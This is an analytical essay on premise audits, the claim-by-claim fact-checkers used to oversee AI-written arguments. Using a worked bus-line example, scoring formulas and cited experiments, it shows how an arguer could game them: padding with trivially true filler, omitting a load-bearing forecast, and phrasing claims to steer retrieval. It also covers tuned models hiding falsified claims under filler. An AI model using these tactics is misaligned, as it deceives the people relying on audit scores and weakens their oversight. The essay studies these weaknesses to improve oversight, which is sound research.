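# How AI arguers could learn to pass checks on their premises without arguing soundly

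## What a premise audit checks and what it can miss

A premise audit checks an argument by looking up the facts it rests on. A program splits the argument into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each, and reports which ones the evidence supports. The technique grew out of work on factual errors in AI-written text, where researchers have used versions of it since 2023. It is appealing for overseeing AI systems because someone who cannot judge a long argument about transport budgets can still read a list of short claims with a tick or a cross next to each.

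Problems arise when developers train or prompt the model that writes the argument (the arguer) to do well on the audit. The arguer might raise its score by arguing better, but it might also do so in other ways. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measured reward but does worse at what its designers wanted to measure.

In an invented example, a city asks a model whether to keep bus line 7. The model answers that replacing the line with subsidised taxis would save money, and it gives three premises: the line carried 41,000 passengers last year (P1), the line cost €1.2 million (P2), and a taxi ride costs €11 (P3). On these figures, 41,000 taxi rides would cost €451,000, which is €749,000 less than the bus.

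Suppose all three premises are true. The argument still leans on something the model never wrote down, P4: ridership will not rise. A cheap taxi that comes to the door is a much nicer thing than a bus, and people who used to walk may start taking it. At €11 a ride the saving vanishes once rides exceed about 109,000 a year, a bit more than two and a half times the present number. (Strictly, the city saves something as long as rides stay below that figure, so the argument can survive modest growth. It can't survive a taxi scheme that becomes really popular.)

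### From text to score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later audits follow. They asked language models for biographies, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of a response $y$ is the share of its facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

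Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts and $C$ is the knowledge source. This share is usually called factual precision. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

Min and colleagues explain that the formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because biographies roughly meet these assumptions, and they warned against applying the score to debatable text or to writing that contains deliberate deception. An argument violates the second assumption. If P2 is wrong, the case for taxis may fail, whereas an error about the year the line opened would not affect it.

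Two systems from 2024 extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps that rewrite vague references and drop irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted everything, including jokes and opinions that no search could settle. They built an extractor that keeps only verifiable claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its primary metric.

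*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a more recent system for extracting claims, developed at Microsoft Research. A language model reads each sentence together with its neighbours and the original question. If the sentence contains nothing verifiable, the model labels it "No verifiable claims" and Claimify drops it. If the sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the factual part. The next stage checks for ambiguity and discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts, if readers would probably disagree about what it means. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. The last stage splits the remaining sentences into short claims.

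Claimify works well for finding checkable facts. Annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers and found a factual claim in 63% of them, and Claimify's sorting agreed with theirs on 91.8%. But the other 37% never reach a verifier, which is a problem when the text is an argument. Metropolitansky and Larson count recommendations about what one ought to do as unverifiable, which is sensible for fact-checking. An extractor of this kind would probably also discard "replacing the line would save money", because it is a forecast about a scheme that nobody has tried. The audit would then leave out the conclusion and the "therefore" that connects it to the premises, check only P1 to P3, and report three out of three.

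The program has to make each claim understandable on its own. "It cost €1.2 million" is useless as a search query unless the program specifies that "it" means line 7. Deciding how much context to add is harder than it looks. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino an influential director in 1930s cinema. The extracted claim "he was a director" is true, but adding the context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. For one unchanged set of biographies, the average score ranged from 33% to about 61%, depending on how the pipeline added context and whether the verifier took it into account.

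**Retrieving evidence.** VeriScore sends the claim itself to Google as the query and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link, so the arguer's wording affects which evidence it finds. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into smaller ones improves accuracy only when each smaller claim gets its own evidence, and that reusing the same evidence for all of them can reduce accuracy.

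**Verifying.** The verifier is the model or program that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. The evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or be inconclusive, but VeriScore labels both of the last two cases "unsupported". When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for 42%. So an "unsupported" label usually means that the search found nothing decisive. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that human annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

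The claims that fail are often the interesting ones. One VeriScore example is the statement that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate title "solidified" his reputation as a great martial artist. A search can confirm the title and the reputation, but it is much less likely to confirm that one solidified the other. Supported claims tended to read like an encyclopedia, and claims about how two things connect tended to fail. An argument consists largely of such connections, so an arguer that drops them and keeps the encyclopedia sentences will look better in the audit.

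FActScore combines its verdicts on individual claims by taking the plain average, while SAFE and VeriScore also give credit for the number of supported claims. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking peer reviews that gives each review comment the score of its weakest premise, on the reasoning that a comment resting on one false premise is wrong however good the others are. This rule is much closer to how arguments work, and the system was less accurate when it averaged the premise scores instead.

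### Errors that appear when nobody is gaming the audit

Splitting a text into claims introduces errors of its own. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, measured the effect by checking the same texts whole and in pieces. They tried three splitting methods, including those of FActScore and VeriScore, and checkers of different strengths. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Chance is 50.

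| Texts and verifier | Whole text | VeriScore's splitting | WiCE's splitting | FActScore's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

AlignScore is the weakest of these verifiers and gains a little from two of the splitting methods. MiniCheck, which verifies the short Wikipedia claims well when they are whole, loses between three and nine points when they are split. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, checking a whole text of complexity $k_o$ succeeds at a rate of $A(k_o)(1-e_r)$, where $e_r$ is the chance that retrieval goes wrong. Checking pieces of lower complexity $k_d$ succeeds at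 a rate of $A(k_d)(1-E)$, where $E$ combines the retrieval errors of all the pieces with the errors of the splitting itself. Simpler claims are easier to verify, so $A(k_d)$ is higher than $A(k_o)$, but $E$ grows with the number of pieces. This is consistent with the results on single sentences, where performance fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 (1 is perfect) when a model had to cut each sentence into nine claims.

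For arguments, the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Hu and colleagues read cases where the whole-text check was right and the split check was wrong, and sorted the errors into four kinds. The splitter leaves out context, writes ambiguous claims, breaks simple facts into redundant fragments, or changes the meaning. The first kind covers the omission of core claims and of logical relations between claims, such as "because" or "whereas", and an argument needs both.

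FActScore's method mostly split text too finely, while VeriScore's tended to leave things out. For example, a passage on the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter lists delays, budget trouble and doubts about its engine and stealth, then ends by saying what the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore's extractor kept the list but dropped the last sentence, which is the closest the passage comes to a conclusion. Some of these errors can be fixed. When the researchers had a model look for them and redo the split, accuracy with FActScore's method on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

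Other checks of extraction had much better results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual review of 410 extracted claims, in which one misstated its source and 13 needed outside context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which examined veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 splits, but they were mostly minor and had very little effect on the scores. Both tests used informative answers rather than arguments, which probably explains much of the difference.

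Splitting works less well on review comments, which are closer to arguments, even when a newer model does it. In the PremiseCheck tests, Song and colleagues sampled correct comments that the system had flagged as suspicious, all from reviews of language-processing papers. They traced 58% of these false alarms to the splitting step, where a premise added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had said. Splitting errors can also make the check too lenient. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes claims with several parts that were not split and then passed on evidence for only some of the parts.

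### True premises and sound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid when the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound when it is valid and the premises are true. A premise audit tests the truth of the premises indirectly, by searching for support for them, and does not test whether the conclusion follows.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example in which a model's advice cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule exists, so the advice passes a citation check. But whether this rule or another one controls the case depends on who the parties are and on the date, and the advice turns out to have no support.

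A load-bearing premise is one without which the conclusion no longer follows. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) offers a practical test, devised for written records of engineering decisions. Under this test, an earlier decision is a premise of a later one if reversing it would mean the later one needs review. Two AI annotators agreed on 61 such links. The later document mentioned the decision it depended on in 42 of them and did not in 16, and the annotators disagreed about the other three. Engineers presumably had no motive to hide anything, so unstated premises seem to be common in ordinary writing. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and the case for scrapping line 7 is one because it leaves P4 unstated.

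One response is to rebuild the argument before checking it. *ReviewScore* (2025) argues that checking sentences one by one misses the underlying logic. It reconstructs each criticism in a peer review as a set of explicit and implicit premises that must together imply the conclusion, then checks the premises. PremiseCheck also prompts its language model for implicit premises.

The results so far are modest. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, PremiseCheck scored the faulty one lower 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 did about as well when it read the whole paper. PremiseCheck also does not check for errors of judgment, such as misjudging whether a concern matters at all. Language models can propose missing steps, as one does in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026). But no database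 holds next year's ridership, so an audit that recovers P4 still needs a way to handle a premise it cannot look up.

The bus argument shows three ways to exploit these gaps. The crudest is filler, true and easily verified claims that do nothing to support the conclusion. The arguer might add that line 7 stops at the station and that the city licenses its taxis. If P3 then fails the check, it is one failure among many passes. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is human and gets a perfect score. A relevance filter would catch some filler but not all of it, since the station stop is relevant to line 7 even though it has no bearing on the cost.

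The arguer can also keep the verifier from checking the premise its conclusion depends on. It can leave P4 unsaid, or write something like "the scheme would suit the city's travel needs", which an extractor will discard as opinion. It can also word the contested claim so that the search finds supporting evidence. A search based on "towns that switched to subsidised taxis have reported stable ridership" will find the towns that reported it, and may well miss the ones where demand doubled.

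### One audit, a training reward, a debate

How much these errors matter depends on how people use the audit. Suppose a city official runs it once, on an argument whose author had no audit in mind. The errors are then accidental. They add noise to the score and may favor some writing styles over others, but nothing has steered the argument towards the audit's weaknesses. The official learns something about P1 to P3 and has only P4 left to think about.

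When the audit is used as a training reward, the model writes many arguments, the audit scores each one, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Consistent errors in the audit that were otherwise harmless noise then affect what the model learns. If arguments that omit their forecasts score slightly higher on average, the model will drift towards omitting forecasts, even if nobody intends to deceive.

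Debate is an oversight method in which models argue against each other before a judge, who decides which side is right. The judge can be a person or another model, and may know less than either debater. An audit could give the judge checked facts, and the opponent could add what the audit lacks by saying that ridership will rise and that the whole saving depends on it. In principle this is the best answer to a hidden premise. It works only if the opponent finds P4 and the judge gives one unverifiable objection more weight than a list of premises that passed the audit. A debater whose training rewards winning might learn to produce such a list.

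No published experiment appears to have trained an arguer directly against an audit of its own premises and then checked whether its arguments became more or less sound. Researchers have prompted and tuned models to inflate factuality scores, used such scores as rewards for factual answers, tested checkers on misleading text, and studied persuasion and debate. This work is relevant, but a training run on biographies, though it can reveal padding, can't reveal much about P4 because a biography has no conclusion that could depend on a missing premise.

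## What the scoring rules reward: a worked calculation

Audit scores come from short formulas, so we can calculate what an arguer would gain by padding an argument or leaving out a premise. The arguer doesn't need to find a bug. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that reward hacking often means optimising an objective exactly as its designers wrote it. The remedy is then usually to change what earns the reward. The formulas show only the direction of each rule's incentive, and every result depends on assumptions that can fail. Experiments are needed to test whether real models follow those incentives.

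### The plain average

Suppose the audit extracts $n$ claims and the evidence supports $s$ of them. Adding $k$ fillers that all pass changes the score from $s/n$ to

$$\frac{s+k}{n+k}$$

which is higher whenever at least one claim had failed. To reach a pass mark $t$, the arguer needs

$$k \ge \frac{tn-s}{1-t}$$

In a candid version of the bus argument, the model states P4, that ridership will not rise. The audit finds support for P1 to P3 and none for P4, so the score is 3/4. With a pass mark of 95%, the formula gives (3.8 − 3)/0.05 = 16 as the number of supported sentences the model must add to pass. Adding 16 sentences about the station stop, the taxi licences and the colour of the buses raises the score to 19/20 but gives the city no new information about next year's ridership.

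Padding has diminishing returns, since the first filler claim adds five percentage points and the tenth adds about half a point. A stricter pass mark also requires more filler. For each unsupported claim, an arguer needs 20 claims in total to pass at 95% and 100 to pass at 99%. Deducting five points per claim would remove the gain from padding, but an honest arguer would also lose five points for each of P1 to P4.

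Deleting P4 takes much less work. It raises the score to 3/3, which no amount of filler can match, since $(3+k)/(4+k)$ never reaches 1. The argument also reads better. W. W. Norton's *Implicit Premises*, a chapter of a logic textbook, notes that the unstated premise is sometimes the controversial one, which makes an argument seem more plausible than it is. Its example is the argument that bungee-jumping is dangerous, so there ought to be a law against it. The danger is easy to verify, but the argument leaves out the premise that governments should ban dangerous things.

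The filler calculation assumes that every filler passes. If only a share $q$ pass, the average score approaches $q$ as fillers are added, and the denominator $1-t$ becomes $q-t$. At $q$ = 98%, the arguer needs 27 fillers on average to reach the 95% mark, and its expected score never reaches 99%.

The calculation for omission assumes that the extractor would have kept P4. If the extractor discards all forecasts, as Claimify probably would, the candid arguer also scores 3/3, so leaving P4 out would not improve the score.

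Omission also helps an arguer only if nobody counts the silence against it. Economists argue that if a seller could cheaply prove its product is good but says nothing, buyers should assume the worst, which gives every seller except the worst a reason to speak. People don't seem to be suspicious enough for this to work reliably. In the two-person game in *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, senders withheld less favourable information, and receivers without repeated feedback were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Silence is even harder to interpret in the bus case because nobody can prove next year's ridership, so an honest arguer and an evasive one might both say nothing about it.

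### Other ways to combine the verdicts

The table compares five rules on the same argument, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Scoring rule | P4 stated | P4 stated, 16 fillers added | P4 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Average with credit for quantity | 25% | 95% | 26% |
| Every claim must pass | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two random checks (chance of passing both) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
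| Weighted average (P4 counts triple, filler counts zero) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

**Credit for quantity.** SAFE and VeriScore set a number $K$ of supported claims at which a response counts as complete, then take the harmonic mean of completeness and precision. With $S$ supported claims out of $N$, and $S$ no larger than $K$, the score is $2S/(N+K)$. The table uses $K$ = 20. As intended, the rule stops a model from earning a perfect score with one safe sentence, but it also makes adding filler the arguer's best way to raise its score. Jiang and colleagues observe that more facts do not always mean better coverage, even when none of them repeats another. Dropping P4 alone gains the arguer almost nothing under this rule, but dropping it and adding 17 fillers brings the score to 100%.

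**Every claim must pass.** Under this rule, filler cannot make up for a failed claim, and it lowers the arguer's expected reward if the verifier sometimes fails true claims. If the verifier wrongly fails 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, sixteen fillers all pass with probability $0.98^{16}$, or 72%, so adding them reduces the expected reward by more than a quarter. Choosing safer trivia would reduce the loss but could not produce a gain. The loss would also be smaller if errors came in clusters, for instance because one bad document misled the verifier about several claims.

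PremiseCheck's weakest-premise score has the same property, since adding claims never raises a minimum. But the strict rules heavily penalise candour. With the same 2% error rate, P1 to P3 all pass 94% of the time, so an arguer that writes down P4 goes from a 94% chance of reward to none. Each honest premise also lowers the chance of reward by about 2%, which favours short arguments and, in the extreme, arguments with nothing checkable in them. To prevent this, some other part of the reward has to encourage content.

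**Random checks.** An auditor who can check only two claims might choose them at random. With $r$ checks, the chance of checking P4 is $r/(n+k)$, which falls from 2/4 (50%) to 2/20 (10%) once the arguer has added sixteen fillers. To restore the 50% chance, the auditor would have to check ten claims. Alternatively, making the penalty for a failed check five times as large would restore the expected penalty for stating an unsupported claim. No penalty applies to P4 if the arguer leaves it out.

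This calculation assumes that the auditor doesn't know where to look. In a debate, an opponent who had spotted P4 could direct the check straight to it, and the filler would make no difference. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the opponent can't do this. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent may know that one is flawed but be unable to find it with a reasonable amount of computation, so it does little better than someone checking at random. The subclaims all bear on the answer, so a relevance filter would not remove them, though it might remove filler such as the colour of the buses.

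In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the opponent gives each subclaim a probability, and the debater who made the argument must pick one of those probabilities and show whether it is too high or too low. A debater who has hidden a flaw that neither side can find will not do this reliably, so it loses on average. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, namely those whose conclusion would change with tiny changes in the probabilities. The mathematics assumes a fixed procedure for computing the answer from the subclaims, and a premise cannot be left out of such a procedure the way P4 is left out of a paragraph of prose.

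**Weights.** If claim $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the evidence supports it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Filler with zero weight adds nothing to either sum. Imperfect weights still help a lot. If P4 counts triple and an auditor mistakenly gives each filler a weight of 0.1, the arguer needs 540 fillers to reach 95%.

Weighting makes omission more attractive, however. Dropping P4 gained 25 points under the plain average, but it gains 50 when P4 counts triple, because the candid arguer now scores only 3/6. The more accurately the auditor weights the claims in the text, the more an arguer gains by leaving out the heaviest one. To prevent this, the auditor would have to give weight to premises that the argument needs but omits.

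Research on ordinary question answering provides some evidence for this pattern. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and had a model delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each. For questions with a single right answer, deleting that information barely changed the average FActScore, which went from 82.58% to 82.75%.

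They then had a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scored only the vital ones. This worked well for falsified answers, where precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%, but deletions only lowered it to 72.2%. The share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim fell from 45.0% to 42.2% after the deletions, so the damaged answers looked a little better on this measure.

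The scores that did catch deletions measured coverage of a list of vital points, drawn up from source documents independently of the answer. Coverage fell from 52.4% to 27.5% after the deletions. Such a list is feasible when the question is how many planets there are, but nobody has a ready-made list of what an argument about line 7 should mention. Wanner and colleagues also leave open where numerical weights should come from.

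### Finding the premise that matters

Informativeness is not a good substitute for importance. Jiang and colleagues start from claims that are almost certain to be true of any subject, such as "this person exists". If $h$ is such a claim, another claim $c$ gets a weight based on how surprising it would be to someone who knew $h$:

$$w(c) = \min_h \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

They use these weights to choose among overlapping claims and discard obvious or redundant ones. They would discard "Line 7 is a bus line" but keep "Line 7 stops at the station", because many bus lines don't stop there, even though this claim has no bearing on whether taxis are cheaper.

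A more direct method is to suppose that a premise is false and ask whether the conclusion still follows. Plumer's *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) gives a precise version for a type of question in the US Law School Admission Test. In this version, an argument needs an assumption only if the rest of the argument could not be good reasoning if the assumption were false.

The claim that line 7 stops at the station is filler, because denying it doesn't change the arithmetic. The saving would survive modest growth in ridership, so the argument doesn't need P4 as written, only the weaker claim that rides will stay below about 109,000 a year. An auditor should therefore test the weakest version of a premise that would still support the conclusion. Otherwise a candid arguer will lose marks for claiming more than the argument needs. The same applies to P1, because the case for taxis would be just as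 strong with 40,000 passengers as with 41,000.

The test needs restrictions. Every argument presupposes that some inferences are justified, and P1 presupposes that line 7 exists. Plumer excludes both kinds of presupposition because neither fills a gap in the reasoning.

The philosopher Robert Ennis objected that someone can always replace a supposedly necessary premise with a narrower one. "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal" seems to need the premise that all dogs are animals, but a stubborn arguer could assume only that all dogs whose names begin with M are animals. Plumer replies that Mike's name plays no special role in the argument, so whatever follows for Mike follows for any dog. This seems right for an arguer who is trying to make sense, but one who is trying to pass an audit might well prefer the narrower premise if it were easier to document.

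Plumer admits a related limit. A hopeless argument cannot be good reasoning whether a given assumption is true or false, so every assumption trivially passes the test. The auditor therefore has to presume first that the argument basically makes sense. Plumer takes his principle of charity from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who withdraws that presumption when people try to persuade by any means. A model that has learned to maximise an audit score may be close to that case.

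A stricter test does not settle which premise is missing either. Some critical-thinking textbooks ask for an assumption $B$ such that the stated premises $A$ together with $B$ imply the conclusion $C$, while $A$ together with not-$B$ implies not-$C$. They also require that $B$ alone does not imply $C$ and, less explicitly, that not-$B$ alone does not imply not-$C$. *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions* (Miller, 2019) proves that if any statement meets all four conditions, so does the unhelpful statement "$A$ is true exactly when $C$ is". Except in extreme cases, many other statements meet them too. Two competent auditors could therefore reconstruct different missing premises from the same text, and an arguer asked to fill the gap could offer whichever looks best.

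Planners have long faced this problem and use a looser test. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at the research institute RAND for the US Army. It calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans. It also warns that organisations rarely write down all such assumptions, and that the implicit ones become evident only after reflection and study.

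They next ask what could plausibly happen within the planning period to make an important assumption fail. This helps with weighting assumptions. The bus argument also depends on the city still having taxis next year, but that is so likely that it hardly needs an audit. They then define "signposts", which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more vulnerable. A search cannot verify P4, but an auditor could ask the arguer how many monthly rides would eliminate the saving, and the city could watch whether ridership was approaching that number.

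Researchers have begun to automate parts of this search. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a model trained to break a claim into questions, with separate rewards for whether each question is necessary and whether the questions together cover what matters. If someone cannot recover the known correct verdict from the answers alone, the model has missed something important. This is a useful check for omissions when the correct verdict is known, but the city is still trying to find the correct verdict for line 7.

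### Support or no contradiction

All these sums also depend on what counts as a pass. VeriScore passes a claim only if the evidence supports it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a verifier instead compares the whole response with retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims, and gives a training reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

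The criteria agree when the sources clearly confirm or clearly refute a claim. They differ when the sources are silent.

| Claim | What the sources contain | Support required | No contradiction required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 7 stops at the station | The timetable confirms it | Pass | Pass |
| Line 7 carried 410,000 passengers last year | The city's report gives 41,000 | Fail | Fail |
| Taxi rides will stay below 109,000 a year | Nothing | Fail | Pass |
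| Taxis would suit residents' needs better | Nothing decisive | Fail | Pass |

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says that systems routinely treat a lack of support for a claim as evidence that it is false, and calls this the field's most persistent semantic problem. *SoK* also frames contradiction as a question of consistency rather than retrieval, and notes that confirming and refuting a claim are not symmetric tasks.

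If the evidence supports a claim with probability $a$, contradicts it with probability $c$ and does neither with probability $u$, the average score is $a$ under the first criterion and $a+u$ under the second. The difference, $u$, can be large. At the rates Song and colleagues found when people labelled claims for VeriScore, the same claims would average 55% under the first criterion and over 97% under the second.

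Requiring support pushes the arguer towards trivial filler, because its $a$ is close to 1, while forecasts and causal claims mostly fail. If the check requires only that nothing contradicts a premise, the arguer can safely make a vague claim, such as that taxis "suit residents' needs better", or invent a specific one about something on which nobody has published.

The contradiction criterion has one advantage for arguments. It usually lets the arguer state P4 without penalty, so the arguer has less reason to hide it, and an opponent or a human reader can then attack it. The arguer can also write that nobody knows how ridership will respond. Chen and colleagues intend this option for factual questions, where their reward gives full marks for admitting uncertainty. But if the search finds a town where taxi demand doubled and the verifier treats that as a contradiction, the arguer again scores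 higher by leaving P4 out.

Both criteria depend on retrieval, but poor retrieval affects them in opposite ways. If every retrieved document is irrelevant, every claim fails the rule that requires support and passes the rule that requires only that no document contradict it.

The choice of criterion also limits which scoring rules are practical. If claims are independent, which is only roughly true, a response with ten claims at VeriScore's rates would have all ten supported about once in 400 attempts, but would have none contradicted about three times in four. A rule that requires support for every claim would therefore give rewards too rarely for a model to learn much from them.

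### How training selects a habit

Nothing in these calculations requires an arguer that understands the audit. Chen and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

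where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight arguments about line 7. Six state P4 and score 0.75, and two happen to leave it out and score 1. The two get an advantage of +1.73 and the six get −0.58, so training pushes the model towards leaving P4 out. This happens whatever the reason those two lacked a forecast, even if the model was only being brief.

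The formula compares each response only with the rest of its group and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would have been exactly the same if leaving P4 out had scored 0.76 instead of 1. A one-point bias in the audit can therefore affect training as much as a 25-point bias when nothing else separates the scores. In practice, other differences between responses add variation, so a small bias has a correspondingly small effect in each group, although the effect stays in the same direction over thousands of groups.

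Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version of this objective, if two kinds of response differ in reward by $\Delta$, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for the larger of their two models, a difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A model that originally left out its forecast in one of every hundred arguments would, at the optimum, leave it out more than 99% of the time. This is a limiting case, because real training runs stop well before the optimum and GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figures.

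Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses its "behavioral selection model" to state the general principle that developers should expect AI systems to have whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. For an arguer, such a pattern could be a harmless-looking preference for sentences it can document, or a working theory of what the auditor checks.

Behaviour during training may not show whether an arguer omits forecasts from habit or because it has a theory of the auditor. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. It also warns that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives. If the city replaced its audit with one that asks for forecasts, an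 arguer with a habit would probably keep omitting them until further training, while one with a theory of the auditor would supply them and look for another gap in the audit.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell such cases apart. The researchers implanted in models the belief that automatic graders prefer double quotation marks, then tested whether the models conformed to the graders or to OpenAI's leadership, which preferred single ones. It might also work to implant in an arguer the belief that audits now check forecasts, then see whether forecasts appear in its arguments.

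Penalising only filler could make things worse. Filler is fairly easy to detect but a missing premise is not, so arguers might learn to leave out premises instead. Something similar happened in the settings studied in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), where developers could detect only some reward hacks. When they penalised those hacks, the models converged on using the undetectable ones at a high rate. This is only an analogy, since the experiments did not involve audits of arguments.

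Selection can happen even when no training changes the model. Suppose a quarter of a model's drafts leave out P4 by chance, and a developer generates eight drafts and keeps the one with the best audit score. The probability that at least one draft lacks P4 is $1-0.75^8$, or about 90%. Under the plain average, a draft without P4 will outscore every unpadded draft that includes it.

A developer can instead prompt a model to score well on an audit, either relying on the model's knowledge of how audits work or describing the weakness outright. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about a person, and told it to repeat that fact in different words. A prompted model can use such a trick on its first attempt, and will usually stop when the instruction is removed. But it can't easily exploit, in a single attempt, a flaw that neither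 it nor the person writing the prompt has thought of. Training can, because it needs only a difference in the scores.

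## Experiments that told or tuned models to score well

In July 2024, Jiang and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that filler can raise scores on a real audit. They deliberately taught two language models to write empty biographies, which scored far better than ordinary ones. Later training runs produced related behaviour that nobody had asked for. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for instance, a model rewarded only for factual precision improved its precision by 24.7 points, but it added facts that were less relevant, and its answers beat the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

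### Teaching a model to pad

Jiang and colleagues began with five people from the FActScore dataset and wrote two bad biographies of each by hand. The trivial biographies consisted of statements true of nearly everyone, such as that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has some reputation. The repetitive ones restated one easy fact up to twenty times.

They then showed these examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it write more biographies of both kinds about people from a new set of 1,024. They fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2 on these new biographies. They paired the bad ones with the ordinary request for a biography, so the tuned models padded without being told to.

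Ordinary Mistral biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore. Tuning Mistral to state trivial facts raised its score to 83.0%, and tuning it to repeat facts raised it to 78.0%. GPT-2, a 2019 model that had learned much less about the world, scored 82.2% with trivial facts, 28 points above Mistral's ordinary biographies, but only 35.4% with repetition. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model must have learned at least one true fact about a person before repetition can raise its score.

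About one in six claims in the trivial biographies failed, perhaps because Wikipedia articles rarely state obvious facts, such as that a footballer can move. This limits how high such filler can score, which helps explain why padding raised scores much less where ordinary answers already scored well. With trivial facts, Mistral's score rose from 79.9% to 86.7% on geographic topics, but only from 83.4% to 83.6% on medical questions, which were scored with SAFE.

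Telling a model to be accurate has a much smaller effect than teaching it to make trivial claims. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same version of Mistral and the same kind of biographies, and told the model to output only information it was 90% confident in. Only 3.8% of the biographies reached a FActScore of 90%, compared with 5.5% when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

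Tuning worked better than telling. Gong and colleagues took biographies the model had written, measured its confidence in each fact, and deleted the least certain facts until the rest met a target. A model tuned on these edited texts reached the 90% target in 12.6% of biographies. When they asked for 100%, it got a perfect score in 23.6% of biographies, while the untuned model never got one.

In a biography, leaving out a doubtful birth date is honest caution. But the same procedure, applied to arguments about line 7, would delete whatever the model was least sure of, even if nobody intended any evasion. That would very likely be P4, the forecast that ridership will not rise.

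### Hiding errors under filler

A second experiment tested whether padding could make up for false statements. Jiang and colleagues ran ordinary biographies through FActScore, took the claims that passed, and had a language model falsify each one with 50% probability. Another model merged the claims back into readable text. The researchers then appended sentences from the tuned models, and fewer than ten were enough for the corrupted biographies to outscore the clean ones.

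For the bus argument, this would be like doubling the cost of the line in P2 and then describing the timetable at length.

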